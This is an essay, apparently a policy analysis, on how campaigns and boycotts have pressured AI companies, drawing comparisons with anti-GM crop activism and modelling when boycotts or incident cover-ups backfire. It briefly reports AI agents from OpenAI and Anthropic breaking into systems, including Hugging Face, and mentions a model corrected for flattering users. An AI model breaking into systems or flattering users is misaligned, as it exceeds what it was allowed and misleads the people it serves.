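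Supermarkets were important because they stood between the seed companies and the public and could easily buy other ingredients. The nearest equivalents for AI are the banks and other businesses that buy access to models. These customers would find it harder to do without the product, but developers now depend on them more than before. OpenAI's customers had little influence over it when it was losing money and relying on investment, whereas Anthropic now has a lot of revenue to protect.

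Some protesters against genetically modified (GM) crops destroyed plants in trial fields. One British wheat trial needed an extra £180,000 of security, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, though new restrictions were probably also a cause. Sabotage is a poor model for AI campaigners, even apart from the moral objections, because a developer that spends billions on data centres can easily pay for more guards.

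Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops won in Europe, but the crops spread elsewhere. In 2018 farmers grew them on less than 100,000 hectares in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. Europeans who didn't want GM crops near them still got what they wanted. A similar result for AI would do little to reassure someone who fears it could cause human extinction, because a model trained abroad could be just as dangerous.

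The campaign's success is also weak evidence that its claims were right. Major scientific reviews have found no evidence that approved GM foods are more dangerous to eat than conventional ones. Campaigns can persuade people to oppose a fairly safe technology, so AI campaigners can't treat growing public support as proof of the danger.

### What the public thinks about AI

Americans were uneasy about AI well before the events of 2026. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. In 2023 polls, more than half supported a pause on some kinds of AI development.

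However, people can agree with a pollster without caring much about the subject, and in 2023 fewer than 1 in 200 Americans named AI as the country's most important issue. Politicians can safely ignore a view that doesn't affect how people vote. In November, voters in several places backed limits on data centres, and those votes are better evidence of political strength than any of these polls. But many of those voters were probably thinking about electricity bills, water or noise, and wouldn't necessarily support a limit on training.

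There is less evidence about which messages work. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants more public debate about extinction, found that people who had seen media coverage of the risk from AI were more likely to support a pause. The study tested news coverage, so it doesn't show how people would react to a blockade. Research on other movements suggests that people are more likely to act on a complaint about injustice than on a probability of disaster. The New York protesters' claims about pensions had this advantage, even though some of the claims were wrong.

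### What AI companies have changed

Companies rarely admit that they gave in to critics, so outsiders have to judge from what else was going on at the time.

| Change | Who had pressed for it | What else could explain it | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google decides not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video, 2018 | About 3,000 of its employees | Little: no law or accident forced it | Pressure from staff |
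| OpenAI stops threatening the shares of former staff who might criticise it, 2024 | Journalists and former staff | Doubts about whether the terms were enforceable | Bad publicity |
| OpenAI drops a plan to end its non-profit's control of the business, 2025 | Former staff, charities and Elon Musk | Two state attorneys general could have challenged the plan | Law, with critics supplying arguments |
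| OpenAI pauses some training and requires more monitoring, 2026 | Marchers in July | The attack on Hugging Face | The incident |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit embedded evaluators, 2026 | Outside evaluators and other critics | The attack, and each company's wish to match the other | The incident, then rivalry |

Campaigners can easily claim too much credit for a company's changes. Hundreds of people marched on OpenAI in July, and by mid-August the company had paused some of its training. But OpenAI said it paused because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which happened on the weekend of the march. Anthropic also paused some training after discovering break-ins by its own models. When several companies make the same change after similar accidents, the accidents are a better explanation than any one protest.

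An assessment of these campaigns should also count their failures. No chief executive made the commitment to pause that protesters demanded in March, and four companies have weakened or dropped pause pledges despite criticism. In September, Amodei changed his position and supported slowing down, but he did not cite protests as a reason. Protests may have made it easier for him to say so publicly, though nobody can measure that.

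The clearest successes came from people who had inside knowledge or did work the company needed, and their demands were narrow. Google, for example, could drop one contract and continue its other AI work. Even that victory didn't last, because Google later dropped its ban on military uses of AI. Campaigners who win a promise need to keep checking that the company honors it, or get it written into law.

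Customers can win quickly too, but they don't always want more safety. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model it had earlier corrected for flattering users too much. Paying customers complained, and the company restored it for them within days.

### How a campaign can backfire

Campaigners can do harm by driving customers to a less careful company. More than a million people have joined the QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT, according to its organisers. Suppose a million people leave a chatbot that seriously harms two users in every million each year. If 60 per cent of them switch to one that harms five in every million and the rest give up chatbots, the expected number of people harmed each year rises from two to three. The boycott reduces harm only if fewer than 40 per cent switch. A boycott of Anthropic carries more of this risk than most, because every rival has a lower grade for its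 precautions. Campaigners can reduce the risk by recommending a safer alternative or asking people to use AI less.

A campaign can also turn a company's staff against its critics. Opponents of GM crops had few sympathisers inside Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, so they had little to lose by calling it "Monsatan". AI campaigners have many sympathisers inside the developers, including people who have publicly said that their employer's product might kill everyone. Those people may find it harder to speak up in a meeting if colleagues associate their concerns with protesters who shoved a guard. But a polite protest may show worried staff that they aren't alone. Neither effect has been measured well, but the Google case suggests that losing support among staff could do a campaign serious harm.

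Pressure can also make companies more secretive. UT Austin's *The emerging downside of consumer boycotts* (2017) reports that politicians distance themselves from boycotted companies, which then turn to forms of political influence that require less disclosure and are harder to trace. Pressure could similarly lead companies to hide safety incidents. Suppose admitting an incident would cost a company $10 million in bad publicity, while hiding it would carry a 25 per cent chance of exposure, which would cost $30 million. Hiding it would cost $7.5 million on average, so the company would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

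Campaigners affect both of those costs. If they boycott the company whenever it admits an incident, and this raises the cost of admitting one to $20 million, hiding incidents becomes even more attractive. If they react mildly to prompt admissions but double the cost of being caught hiding an incident, hiding one costs $15 million on average, more than the $10 million cost of admitting it. So campaigners who want to know what happens inside AI companies should save their harshest criticism for long delays and cover-ups, and press companies that have reported no incidents to explain how they look for them.
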